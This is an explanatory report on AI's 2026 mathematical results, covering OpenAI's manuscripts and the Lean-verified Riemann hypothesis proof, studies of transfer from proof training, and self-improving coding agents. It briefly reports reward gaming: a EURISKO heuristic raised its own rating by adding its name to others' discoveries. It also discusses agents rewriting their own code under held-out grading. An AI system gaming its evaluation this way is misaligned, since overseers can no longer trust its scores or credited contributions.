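On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released a much larger set of 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. They came from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave an unreleased model roughly 4,000 problems, and most results took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the claims include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a well-known problem in theoretical computer science.

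If each family answers about one problem, the model produced a publishable result for about 9% of the problems. Its success rate may have been higher, because OpenAI released only the results it judged significant.

Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one AI agent. OpenAI's earlier work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, took a large swarm of agents and reportedly millions of dollars of computing, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. If the claim about single prompts is true, the results are strong evidence of the model's own ability, since no elaborate scaffold did part of the work. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, advised people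 to treat the claim as unverified until they can use the model and replicate the results. OpenAI published neither the prompts nor the model's name.

The results are also at different stages of checking. According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026), about 42% of the main results have a Lean version. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof, leaving 719, and revised another fourteen. An independent advisory group of mathematicians helped OpenAI decide how to publish the work but, as International Business Times Australia notes, has not endorsed the findings. The formalised results are therefore good evidence of what a general model can prove, but the rest still need to be checked by specialists or formalised in Lean.

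### The Riemann hypothesis

The strongest evidence came on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which for large enough s is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

Mathematicians extend this function to the other complex numbers, apart from s = 1. It is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis is that every other zero has real part 1/2. The hypothesis matters because the zeros control how evenly the prime numbers are spread. For example, there are about 2.2 × 10^18 primes below 10^20. If the hypothesis holds, the standard formula for estimating their number is off by less than 20 billion.

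Alpöge released about 17 million lines of Lean but did not release a conventional paper. According to Hindustan Times, he said that a written version would be unreadable and that a machine-generated draft ran to more than 250,000 pages. Engadget's *Anthropic employee claims to have proven the most famous math problem* reports that the work took about six weeks.

He and Claude shared the mathematical work. According to Hindustan Times, Alpöge started from a 1969 argument by Sergei Stepanov, who had proved a similar statement in a simpler setting that mirrors the whole numbers. Stepanov's proof relies on a technique from calculus that doesn't work for whole numbers, so Alpöge replaced it with a chain of mathematical transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. Alpöge credits Claude with the crucial steps near the end and says he isn't yet an expert in the parts it worked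 out. An expert therefore chose the problem and the starting idea, and the model then went beyond what he could follow.

### How far the proof has been verified

The most authoritative account is the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint statement published the day after the release. It expresses "full confidence" in the proof. The Lean Focused Research Organisation, which develops Lean, and the Mathlib Initiative endorsed it.

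The communities first checked that the theorem stated the hypothesis correctly. They didn't have to trust Alpöge's translation, because Mathlib already contained a definition that experts had examined. That definition matches the usual statement except that it also excludes s = 1, where Mathlib gives zeta a placeholder value because Lean requires a function to have a value everywhere. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem is exactly Mathlib's statement.

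Dozens of people then compiled the code. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) reports that all 175,187 files compiled without errors and that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, so the proof does not rely on an extra axiom as the nonsense proof of Fermat's Last Theorem did. The independent kernel nanoda checked the full proof in about 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, a tiny fraction of the time needed to find the proof.

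Kumar had found a way to fool Lean's kernel and nanoda at once, so agreement between those two might not reassure everyone. The communities also used con-leche and con-ron, checkers formally proved, relative to set theory, to be unable to accept a false proof. They ran all of these checkers on a plain export of the proof so that any malicious code in the original files couldn't interfere.

The verified theorems also include a version of the hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of functions related to the zeta function. News reports call this the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, but Sutherland notes that it doesn't cover more general L-functions.

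Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to rewrite the proof in about 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original length. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo, who tracked the checks of both versions, reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the short version proves the same five theorems and that six kernels accepted it.

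### What mathematicians still lack

By early December, nobody had published a complete proof that people can read. Rubinstein's 265-page draft explanation derives the hypothesis from one main inequality and reduces that inequality to thirteen further statements, but it proves none of them outright and takes some of what it needs from the Lean code. Holtz (2026), in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, gives a much shorter derivation but also leaves the key arithmetic bound unproved. Two other accounts, of 1,687 and 1,155 pages, follow the argument in detail, but AI systems wrote much of the text and no one has completed a full independent review, according to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*.

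Formal acceptance will take longer. Unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved on 22 November. The institute's rules require publication in a suitable outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. Mathematicians are also studying a rival 900-page draft that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

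None of this gives much reason to doubt the theorem, since a proof can establish a result even if only machines have checked it from start to finish. But people don't understand why the proof works, so they can't easily judge how much of the argument was new and how much Claude assembled from existing mathematics.

### The reverse of the proposed order

The bootstrapping proposal is to build a strong theorem prover first, in the hope that it will lead to general ability. By the end of 2026 a strong prover existed, but its developers had largely started with general ability. They pretrained a general language model on human writing, trained it further, and found that it could prove research theorems and use Lean to check the proofs. EasyProver, which uses an unmodified general model, is another example.

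The proof of the Riemann hypothesis also shows what the pretraining provided. It connects prime numbers with elliptic curves, theta functions and other subjects that mathematicians developed over many generations. Rubinstein has compiled a census of the published results that the Lean code uses. A system like Minimo would have had to rediscover all of these results, along with the definitions needed to state them.

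But pretraining on human text can't be the whole explanation. Language models had broad knowledge for years before they could reliably solve olympiad problems. Developers then added extensive reinforcement learning, much of it on mathematics and code, where a machine can check the answer. Tworek attributes much of the 2025 olympiad model's success to that training. OpenAI later said that a model had resolved more than 100 open problems in less than a month of training, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. So the general models of 2026 may owe much of their skill to the loop that the proposal describes.

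The laboratories don't publish how much of their training uses checkable tasks, or how much of that involves Lean. Without those figures, we can't tell from the new proofs whether the loop created most of the ability behind them or merely made existing knowledge easier to use. A direct test would train two copies of the same base model with equal computing power, one on checkable tasks and the other on more human text. Both would then attempt the same new theorems many times, and Lean would check every proof. OpenAI and Anthropic could run this comparison on their strongest models, but neither is known to have published one.

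## Whether skill at proofs and code spreads to other reasoning

The data route depends on skill at proofs and programs transferring to other kinds of reasoning, as Szegedy expected it would. The strongest provers of 2026 started out as general models, so their broad abilities aren't evidence that training on proofs produced those abilities.

Near transfer is from formal mathematics to ordinary mathematics, for example from Lean proofs to a written solution of a school problem. Middle transfer is to logic puzzles and science questions, which still have definite answers. Far transfer would improve judgement, language and action in the world, such as advising a patient whose symptoms fit two diseases. Most experiments test near and middle transfer, and success in those tests doesn't guarantee far transfer.

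### What a fair test needs

Suppose engineers train a model on Lean proofs and its score on science questions rises from 40% to 46%. Any extra training might have caused the gain, perhaps by teaching the model to finish with a clearly marked answer. The engineers need a control, a second copy of the model trained for the same computing time on other material. Both copies also need the same computation budget at test time, in case the proof-trained model writes longer answers and so uses more computation per question. The test questions have to be new to both copies.

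*From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of language models in formal mathematics, adds prompts and tools to the list of things to keep equal. Tools can make a large difference. *MAGENTA* (Leang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline in which one model answers a problem in ordinary language and other models translate the answer into Lean and try to prove it. The pipeline sends mathematical errors back to the first model for another attempt. It raised average accuracy across three sets of competition problems by 8.6 to 25.8 points, depending on the first model. A test of transfer has to remove the checker, because the pipeline involved no training and the first model is no better than before without Lean.

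### From Lean to ordinary mathematics

In *Theorem Prover as a Judge for Synthetic Data Generation* (2025), Leang, Hong and colleagues used Lean to select training examples written in ordinary language. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o each wrote a solution to a newly generated problem. GPT-4o translated the solutions into Lean, which checked their steps. If both solutions passed, a smaller model learned to imitate them. If only one passed, the smaller model learned to prefer it to the other. The team discarded problems for which neither solution passed.

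Training on 3,508 such examples gave mostly small gains. Llama-3.1-8B rose from 82.4% to 83.8% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and from 53.5% to 57.1% on the multiple-choice problems in AQUA. Llama-2-7B, a much weaker model, rose from 39.4% to 59.4% on simple arithmetic problems, while Mistral-7B fell by about a point on GSM8K. Every test was mathematical. The main results compare the trained models with untrained ones, so some of the gain may come from copying GPT-4o rather than from Lean's checks on its work.

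Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *LeanPRM*, ran a better-controlled experiment. They trained models to find mistakes in written proofs, which usually requires people to label each step as right or wrong. They got the labels from Lean instead:

1. A Claude model writes a proof in numbered sentences and pairs each sentence with a Lean step. It never sees Lean's response, so it can't repair its mistakes.
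2. Lean checks the steps in order. Every sentence before the first failure counts as correct, and that sentence and all later ones count as incorrect.
3. A second model reads the error message and decides whether the mathematics was wrong or only the Lean code. The team keeps a failed proof only if the mathematics was wrong.

The resulting collection has 10,634 proofs with 152,005 labelled steps. The verifier, the model that learns to judge proofs, sees only the ordinary sentences. For a proof with a mistake in it, its reward is

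0.7 × R_c × R_i + 0.3 × V

R_c is the share of correct steps that the verifier labels correct, R_i is the share of incorrect steps that it labels incorrect, and V is 1 if its overall verdict is right and 0 otherwise. Suppose the last four steps of a ten-step proof are wrong. A verifier that catches three of them, labels the six correct steps correct and rejects the proof scores 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 = 0.825. A verifier that labels every step correct and accepts the proof scores 0.

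The team trained three copies of Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, for the same number of updates. One trained on Lean's labels and another on PRM800K, a collection of about 800,000 human-written labels. The third trained on solving problems, to test whether skill at mathematics alone makes a model a good verifier. The table gives percentage scores on five tests of proof checking.

| Training | LeanPRM-Bench | Hard2Verify | ProcessBench | PRMBench | IMO-GradingBench |
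|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.2 | 37.1 | 74.3 | 42.5 | 53.8 |
| Human labels | 60.3 | 63.1 | 83.0 | 43.3 | 57.0 |
| Solving problems | 48.3 | 33.6 | 71.2 | 41.5 | 52.4 |
| Lean labels | 74.7 | 72.8 | 74.9 | 47.4 | 66.4 |

The model trained on Lean's labels came first on four of the five tests. LeanPRM-Bench was made by the same process as that model's training data, so the other four tests are better evidence, and the model came first on three of them. ProcessBench favours the model trained on human labels, because it contains short solutions of the kind that people had labelled for PRM800K.

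This is good evidence of near transfer, because a formal checker improved the judgement of a model that never reads formal proofs. The evidence would be stronger if Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had also trained a verifier on the same proofs with labels from a language model. Without that control, they can't tell how much of the gain came from Lean and how much from practice on this kind of proof. The labels were also noisy. Claude Opus 5 examined 30 steps that the process had marked as wrong in each of the two most common classes of mathematical error, and judged 13 of the 30 to be sound in both classes. The practical benefit was modest. When the verifier chose among 16 proofs of an Olympiad problem, it picked a correct one 35.9% of the time, compared with 32.4% for a random choice.

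The third copy's results are evidence against the hope that reasoning skill spreads by itself. Practice raised its success on new problems from 30.0% to 47.5%, but it got no better at checking proofs, a closely related skill in the same subject, and it did slightly worse than the untrained model on all four outside tests.

Transfer can be uneven even within Lean. *PhysProver* (2026) reports on a prover trained on physics problems written in Lean. With 16 attempts per problem, it matched or slightly beat its starting model on miniF2F as a whole, but did worse on the benchmark's AIME problems.

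### What mathematical training does to other abilities

The largest study of middle transfer, *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025), used ordinary mathematics instead of Lean. It examined more than 20 public models trained for reasoning. Most of those that did well in mathematics did not transfer their gains to other subjects. Models trained by reinforcement learning transferred their gains much better than models trained to imitate written solutions.

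These models differed in many other ways, so Huan and colleagues trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on about 47,000 math problems. One copy learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct final answer. Another learned to imitate solutions written by the larger Qwen3-32B, after the team removed those with wrong answers. The table shows some of their scores, in percent.

| Benchmark | Subject | Before | After reinforcement learning | After imitation |
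|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Competition mathematics | 60.4 | 87.8 | 85.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate science | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
| HeadQA | Medicine | 37.6 | 40.2 | 34.8 |
| ACPBench | Planning | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
| MC-TACO | Common sense | 67.7 | 74.0 | 38.2 |
| IFEval | Following instructions | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |
| CoQA | Questions in conversation | 10.0 | 28.2 | 1.7 |

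The two copies ended up almost equally good at MATH-500, but only reinforcement learning left the other abilities intact. To summarise the spread, Huan and colleagues defined a transferability index:

index = 100 × (average relative gain on other tasks) / (average relative gain in mathematics)

Reinforcement learning had a transfer index of about 80 for other kinds of reasoning and 29 for tasks that need little reasoning. Each index depends heavily on one benchmark. Scores on ACPBench, which tests planning, rose from 10.7 to 65.4, a relative gain of 511%, and without that benchmark the first index falls to about 15. The second falls to about 5 without CoQA, which tests conversational question answering. The starting model answered 42.6% of the graduate science questions correctly, so its very low scores on planning and conversation may partly reflect badly presented answers. The 15-point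 gain in graduate science is more convincing evidence of transfer than either index.

Huan and colleagues also measured how much each kind of training changed the model. They had the trained models write a resignation email. After reinforcement learning, the starting model and the trained model ranked only 14 tokens in the text differently. After imitation training, they ranked 158 differently, including many like "Wait" and "Alternatively", which suit a hard calculation but not a short email.

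This result matters for how engineers would carry out the data route. A prover that learns from its own attempts changes its behavior in small steps. Training a broader model on its verified proofs is closer to the imitation in this experiment, which did the damage even though the solutions had correct answers. Expert iteration combines the two, since the model imitates accepted text that it wrote itself. The experiment didn't test expert iteration, so the damage might have come from imitation itself or from the unfamiliar source of the text.

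The experiment also did not compare the model with a copy trained by reinforcement learning on another subject or with useless rewards. Random rewards had already improved an earlier Qwen model's mathematics, so part of the gain here may come from reinforcement learning itself, whatever the subject or rewards. Repeating the experiment with other model families would help settle this.

*Does Learning Mathematical Problem-Solving Generalize to Broader Reasoning?* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared five kinds of mathematical training on eight tests of general reasoning. Several of the comparisons are fairer because the models trained with and without mathematics also trained on the same kind of general conversation.

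Further pretraining on mathematical text improved one model on six of the eight general tests, but improved another, which had a different starting model and collection of text, on only four. Training Mistral-7B to imitate short solutions raised its GSM8K score from 40.7% to 72.4% but lowered its score on six of the eight general tests.

LIMO, a 32-billion-parameter model, learned from only 817 long solutions in which the writer checks and corrects the work. It beat its starting model by a relative 10.2% on graduate science questions and 11.8% on logic questions. This seems to contradict the damage that Huan and colleagues found from imitating long solutions, but LIMO had less opportunity to lose its other skills because it used far fewer examples and started from a model that could already follow instructions.

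LIMO also wrote much longer answers in other subjects, and Zhou and colleagues think this habit explains the gains. If so, the gains are real but limited, because the model learned from mathematics to put more effort into each question, and it could probably have learned that from any subject with long worked solutions. Giving both models the same number of tokens would show how much the reasoning itself had improved.

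### Code and logic

*LeanReasoner* (Jiang, Fonseca and Cohen, 2024) cites an older form of the transfer claim, in which work by Yao Fu and colleagues from 2022 and 2023 suggested that powerful language models owed their advanced reasoning to training on code. One could test this directly by pretraining two models that differ only in the share of code in their training data.

Later results from training after pretraining were mixed. In Absolute Zero, training on Python tasks improved mathematics a lot for Qwen models but only a little for Llama. Zhou and colleagues tried a public collection of coding exercises and two broader collections of reasoning tasks. None produced satisfactory gains across many subjects, so the problem wasn't simply that mathematics was a poor choice of training material.

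LeanReasoner tested whether mathematical proofs help with everyday logic. In one of its problems, every animal is either a rabbit or a squirrel, all rabbits are cute, all squirrels are skittish, and nothing skittish is still. Rock is still, so it isn't skittish and can't be a squirrel. It must therefore be a rabbit, which means it is cute. GPT-4 translated such problems into Lean, and a small model searched for the proofs.

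A small model trained only on the mathematical proofs in Mathlib was tested on FOLIO, a collection of logic puzzles. It proved none of the 28 problems that had been correctly translated into Lean, partly because it kept trying tactics meant for arithmetic. After further training on 27 logic proofs, it proved 24 of the 28, while a version without the Mathlib training proved 20. On the full set of 204 problems, the versions with Mathlib training answered 78.4% or 82.6% correctly, depending on the style of the logic proofs, and the version without it answered 66.2%. Training on mathematical proofs therefore made the model better at logic, but only after it had also trained on some logic proofs. The model still worked in Lean, so these results don't show that the benefit extends to reasoning in ordinary sentences.

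*Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) applies a checker directly to the new subject instead of relying on transfer. Its method, Proof-R1, trains a model on logic problems with premises stated both in ordinary language and as formulas. For each step, the model states a conclusion, the earlier facts it relies on and the rule it uses. A solver then checks whether those facts could be true while the conclusion is false. If they can't, the conclusion follows, and later steps may use it.

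A badly formed step scores 0, and one whose conclusion doesn't follow scores 0.1. A step that follows but misapplies its rule or makes no progress scores 0.3, and one that passes every check scores 1. The model also earns credit for a correct final answer, but only on the steps the answer depends on, so training doesn't reward unnecessary steps in a successful attempt.

Zhang and colleagues trained on one collection of logic problems and tested on two others.

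| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| FOLIO, average accuracy | 88.9% | 90.9% |
| FOLIO, at least one of three attempts correct | 98.0% | 98.0% |
| FOLIO, steps that pass the rule check | 38.9% | 59.7% |
| ProofWriter, average accuracy | 80.9% | 94.9% |
| ProofWriter, at least one of three attempts correct | 90.7% | 98.0% |
| ProofWriter, steps that pass the rule check | 51.8% | 85.5% |

The clearest gain is in the quality of the reasoning. The model could already reach nearly all the FOLIO answers within three attempts, and training mainly improved its justifications. FOLIO also requires rules about "all" and "some" that were missing from the training problems, so the model generalised slightly beyond its training. But both the training and the test problems were in logic. The result supports building checkers for more kinds of reasoning, but it doesn't show whether training on theorem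 proving would have helped.

### When training narrows a model

Specialised training can remove abilities as well as add them. Zhou and colleagues found that if the final stage of training consists of hundreds of thousands of mathematical examples, a model can stop understanding instructions about anything else. In Huan and colleagues' experiment, the imitation-trained model lost 27 points on following instructions. One of the Absolute Zero team's comparison models had also become worse at programming after mathematical training.

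These examples all involve ordinary mathematics, and the evidence for Lean provers is less direct. The guide in Self-Guided Self-Play, a copy of a Lean prover, needed extra training to keep to the required answer format. Yuan, Sehwag and colleagues (2026) found in *MathAdv* that hints in ordinary language help general models write Lean proofs but can make specialised provers worse. Both results would make sense if the provers had lost some of their ability to use ordinary text. Neither paper compares a prover with its own base model, so we can't tell how much of that ability, if any, it lost.

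Yuan and colleagues also had experts reword 30 problems without changing the mathematics. One original problem was to prove that all weighted averages of three points form a certain triangle. The reworded version was to prove that the triangle is the smallest convex set containing those points, which is equivalent. Most models solved the originals substantially more often than the reworded versions. If a prover's success depends on how a theorem is worded, its skill is still far from being useful in another subject.

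Narrowing doesn't rule out the data route, because engineers can often avoid it. In Huan and colleagues' experiment, reinforcement learning on mathematics left instruction-following intact, and developers can also mix other tasks into the training, as in ProRL. But the proposal works only if practice on proofs improves general ability, not merely preserves it.

### The problem of missing checkers

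The main argument against far transfer is that most of life has no checker and that proofs contain no facts about the world. This small invented theorem shows why the second point matters:

```lean
theorem treat (Patient : Type) (ill needsDrug : Patient → Prop)
    (rule : ∀ p, ill p → needsDrug p)
    (anna : Patient) (h : ill anna) : needsDrug anna :=
  rule anna h
```

A model could practise on millions of theorems about illnesses and drugs without learning any medicine. For example, if everyone with an illness needs a certain drug, and Anna has the illness, then Anna needs the drug. Lean, a proof checker, accepts this proof without checking whether the drug works or whether Anna is ill, because the proof assumes both. A doctor's hardest decisions are about whether such assumptions are true.

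In their work on LeanReasoner, Jiang and colleagues considered a general-knowledge exam and a test of whether a summary agrees with its source, but concluded that Lean could represent very little of the knowledge that either requires. Everyday conversation also involves ambiguity, unstated background knowledge and meaning beyond the literal words, all of which Zhang and colleagues acknowledge their logic problems leave out.

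A defender can reply that the facts may come from the base model's earlier training, which included medical textbooks, so practice on proofs only has to improve how the model reasons with them. The improvement on graduate science questions in Huan and colleagues' experiment fits this reply, since mathematical problems contain little biology or chemistry. The improvement in medicine was much smaller, at 2.6 points, perhaps because those questions depend more on facts than on long reasoning.

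The OpenAI researchers Sébastien Bubeck and Ernest Ryu give a more ambitious version of this reply in The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers explain why math is the road to AGI*. A proof may take days or years of consistent reasoning, and one mistake can ruin it, so a system that writes long proofs has to find and fix its own errors. Bubeck expects this ability to carry over to fields such as biology and materials science. He compares this to students learning mathematics because it trains them to think logically, even if they never write another proof.

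If practice on proofs makes a model even slightly less error-prone in other fields, it could make much longer work possible there. Suppose a project needs 1,000 correct steps in a row. A model that makes an uncorrected mistake in one step out of 1,000 completes the project without error about 37% of the time. If practice on proofs cuts that rate to one in 10,000, the model succeeds about 90% of the time.

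But Bubeck and Ryu offer no measurements of such transfer. Ryu's main example is evidence of skill in mathematics: he solved a 42-year-old problem in optimisation theory with ChatGPT in twelve hours, checking the model's work himself. The care that a proof demands may also depend on getting a clear signal when something is wrong. An algebraic slip eventually produces a contradiction or an error message, while a biologist who relies on a contaminated sample may reason perfectly for months without getting such a signal. The third copy in the LeanPRM experiment is another reason for caution, since it became much better at solving problems but no better at finding mistakes.

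Bubeck also points out that OpenAI's training methods aren't specific to mathematics. This is a good reason to expect progress in other sciences, but it doesn't show that skill at mathematics spreads to them. Using the same methods in biology requires a reward in biology, and the improvement would then come from practice in biology.

The LeanPRM verifier suggests another way to reward work that no formal checker can read. A formal checker can be used to train a model that judges ordinary text, and that model could then supply the reward. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues hope to extend the approach to arguments that a machine can check only in part, using test suites for code or simulators for science. So far they have shown that it works within mathematics, where every sentence in the training data was paired with a Lean step. In a legal argument, a machine could check whether a deadline had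 passed, but not whether a delay was reasonable. A verifier would have to learn to judge that from examples labeled by people.

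## Coding agents that rewrite themselves

The self-application route could work even without transfer to other subjects, if an automatic programmer can improve the programs it is built from and so get better at making the next improvement. Coding agents are a natural test of this because an agent's scaffold is ordinary code that the agent can read and edit.

### A test for recursion

Suppose an agent's first rewrite adds 4 points to its ability, on a scale with no upper limit, and every later round uses the same resources. The agent's long-run ability depends on how each gain compares with the one before.

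| Each gain compared with the last | First four gains | Total after 10 rounds | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half as large | 4, 2, 1, 0.5 | 7.99 | Never passes 8, twice the first gain |
| Equal | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 40 | Grows in a straight line |
| 20% larger | 4, 4.8, 5.8, 6.9 | 104 | Accelerates |

An intelligence explosion of the kind Good described would require the case in the last row. But the size of the gains alone doesn't show whether a system is getting better at improving itself, which Wen and colleagues require for recursive self-improvement. Easy improvements tend to come first, so gains can shrink even as the editor gets better. If a second rewrite adds only 3 points, but the original editor would have added only 2 at that stage, the editor has improved.

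A direct test for acceleration is to give the old and new versions of an agent the same code to improve and the same budget, then compare the results. Benchmark percentages are a poor measure of it because they can't go above 100.

### EURISKO

Douglas Lenat tried to build such a system long before language models. His program AM, from the 1970s, explored elementary mathematics by making small changes to short definitions written in the programming language Lisp. Heuristics told it which results looked interesting. One of AM's changes, rewritten here in Python, started from a test of whether two lists are equal:

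```python
def equal(a, b):
    if not a or not b:
        return not a and not b
    return a[0] == b[0] and equal(a[1:], b[1:])
```

If a program deletes `a[0] == b[0] and` from the last line, the function stops comparing the items and tests only whether the lists have the same length, which is a step towards the idea of number. AM later rediscovered prime numbers and some well-known conjectures about them. It then stopped making discoveries, because Lenat had written its heuristics for simpler concepts and AM couldn't change them.

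EURISKO, the successor, had heuristics that could modify other heuristics and themselves. In 1981 Lenat used it to design a fleet that won a national war-game tournament, and he gave himself about 60% of the credit and the program 40%. One heuristic that EURISKO created earned a very high rating by adding its own name to the list of creators of other valuable discoveries.

Lenat and John Seely Brown explained the difficulty in *Why AM and EURISKO Appear to Work* (1984). AM had succeeded largely because many useful mathematical ideas have very short definitions in Lisp, so a small change to one definition often produces another meaningful idea. Heuristics took much more code, and small changes to it usually produced nonsense. Small changes became useful again only after Lenat designed a new language that split each heuristic into many small named parts. Much of the program's ability to improve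 itself therefore came from a person's choice of representation.

Lenat later turned to Cyc, a project to write down common-sense knowledge by hand, because he believed learning programs needed far more knowledge to start from. Modern language models get much of that knowledge from pretraining. They can also make sensible changes to long programs, so the obstacle Lenat and Brown described is much smaller for today's coding agents.

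### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine has to prove that a rewrite is beneficial before making it. Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues replaced the proof with a benchmark in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025). Their system works as follows:

1. An archive starts with one simple coding agent, which consists of a language model with tools for running commands and editing files.
2. The system picks a parent from the archive. It favours agents with high scores and few children, but weaker agents keep some chance.
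3. A language model reads the record of a task that the parent failed and proposes a general improvement. The parent then edits a copy of its own code to add it.
4. The new agent, or child, attempts a small set of benchmark tasks, followed by more if it does well.
5. The child joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

The last step lets the system return to changes that looked poor at first. An agent with a clumsy new editing tool may score badly, but one of its descendants may fix the tool and outscore the other agents.

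Over 80 rounds, the best score on a set of SWE-bench tasks rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. The run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. In a separate run on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, the best score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Useful changes included editing files more precisely and making several attempts at a problem before choosing one.

Only the scaffold changed during a run. The language model's weights, its trained parameters, stayed the same in every agent. People wrote the procedure for choosing parents and keeping children, and the agents couldn't edit it.

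Zhang, Hu and colleagues also ran a version in which the starting agent made all the edits. Its progress tapered off sooner than the full system's. This suggests that improved agents were also better editors, which is some evidence of recursion. But the system chose parents mainly for their skill at fixing software, assuming this skill would also help them improve agents.

### Choosing parents and evidence

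An agent with a high score can have poor descendants. The *Huxley-Gödel Machine* therefore chooses a parent by the record of its whole family. As Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, it counts the successes S and failures F of an agent and all its descendants, and draws a random number from the distribution

Beta(κ(1 + S), κ(1 + F))

The agent with the highest draw becomes the parent. The average draw is (1 + S) / (2 + S + F), and κ controls how much the draws vary. Suppose agent A solves 8 of 10 tasks but its descendants solve 12 of 40. Its average draw is 21/52, or about 40%. Agent B solves 6 of 10 and its descendants solve 29 of 40, so its average draw is 36/52, or about 69%. The system will usually pick B, even though A itself scored higher.

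The Huxley system also decides when to create another agent and when to keep testing existing ones. If N is the number of tests so far, the system creates an agent only when N^α is at least the number of agents in the archive. With α set to 0.5, for example, it must run 100 tests before adding to an archive of 10 agents. It can therefore concentrate its tests on promising agents, whereas a fixed number of tests per agent wastes many on poor ones.

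This way of choosing parents comes closer to the test for recursion, because an agent that makes good edits should have good descendants. It is still indirect, since a family may also do well because of one lucky edit, or because the language model produced a good idea that it could have produced for any parent.

Liu and colleagues' Mendel Gödel Machine keeps this search method but changes the evidence an agent sees before it edits itself. There are three kinds of edit. The first responds to a single failed task, as in the earlier systems. The second compares the agent's attempts at two tasks to look for a weakness that affects both. The third compares the agent's failed attempt at a task with an attempt at the same task by an agent from another lineage.

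A simple model shows why comparing failures could help. Suppose any of ten parts of the scaffold could have caused a failed task, and two of them are faulty. An editor that picks one at random finds a fault 20% of the time. If a second failure narrows the list to four parts that include both faulty ones, its chance rises to 50%. Liu and colleagues prove that comparison has an advantage in this kind of model if it narrows the list correctly. Two real failures may have unrelated causes, so the proof doesn't show how much the method helps in practice.

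The scaffold raised a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters from 50.8% to 93.3% on Polyglot. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 96.9% with the same scaffold, so the changes weren't useful only to the Qwen model. These scores show that automated editing can greatly improve a fixed model's performance, but they don't show whether the later agents were better editors than the first one.

### Improvement without task scores

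*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, November 2026) removed the benchmark from the self-improvement loop. Its system, ELITE, examines the current agent's code and proposes several improvements. It builds each one separately from the same parent and discards versions that fail basic checks, such as whether the code compiles and offers the required functions.

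The language model then reads the remaining versions and looks for ideas that work well together, repeat each other or conflict. It writes one new agent that combines the compatible ideas. If this agent passes a stricter set of basic checks, it becomes the next parent. None of the candidate agents attempts a benchmark task during this process.

Ren and colleagues then tested the finished agents on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro. The starting agent scored 60.0% and ELITE's final agent scored 85.6%. In the same setting, the Darwin system reached 86.7% and the Huxley system 88.3%, but the Darwin system took 8.8 times as long as ELITE and the Huxley system 3.2 times as long. The gap between ELITE and the Huxley system is less than two tasks, so the result doesn't establish which produces the better agent.

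Performance collapsed when Ren and colleagues removed the basic automatic check that discards invalid versions. The language model's judgement about which code to combine was useful only after this check had removed the broken programs.

If a model can achieve most of the same gain without being given any agent's score, much of the improvement in the earlier systems may come from their models' existing knowledge of how to design coding agents. That knowledge can produce one large gain and then no more. To test for recursion, researchers would have to give the original agent and later ELITE agents the same code to edit and compare the results.

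### AIDE² and its ignition test

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct attempt at such a comparison. The researchers' company, Weco AI, develops agents that improve code by running experiments. Its system, AIDE², has two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent receives code, a measurable goal and a fixed dollar budget, and tries to improve the code. The tasks include training machine-learning models, designing algorithms and improving the scaffolds of other agents.

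In the outer loop, a second agent rewrites the research agent's own code. The system grades each rewritten agent by the average score of its solutions on hidden data and keeps the rewrite only if this grade beats the best so far. The research agent sees a separate public score while it works, so it can't directly optimise the hidden-data grade. The fixed budget also prevents a new version from scoring higher by using more resources.

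In one eight-day run, the system tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven. The best grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, passing the 0.749 scored by Weco's production agent, which people had developed over two years. The accepted rewrites came at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85, with no sign that improvements were arriving faster. In two other complete runs, the system accepted two and four rewrites.

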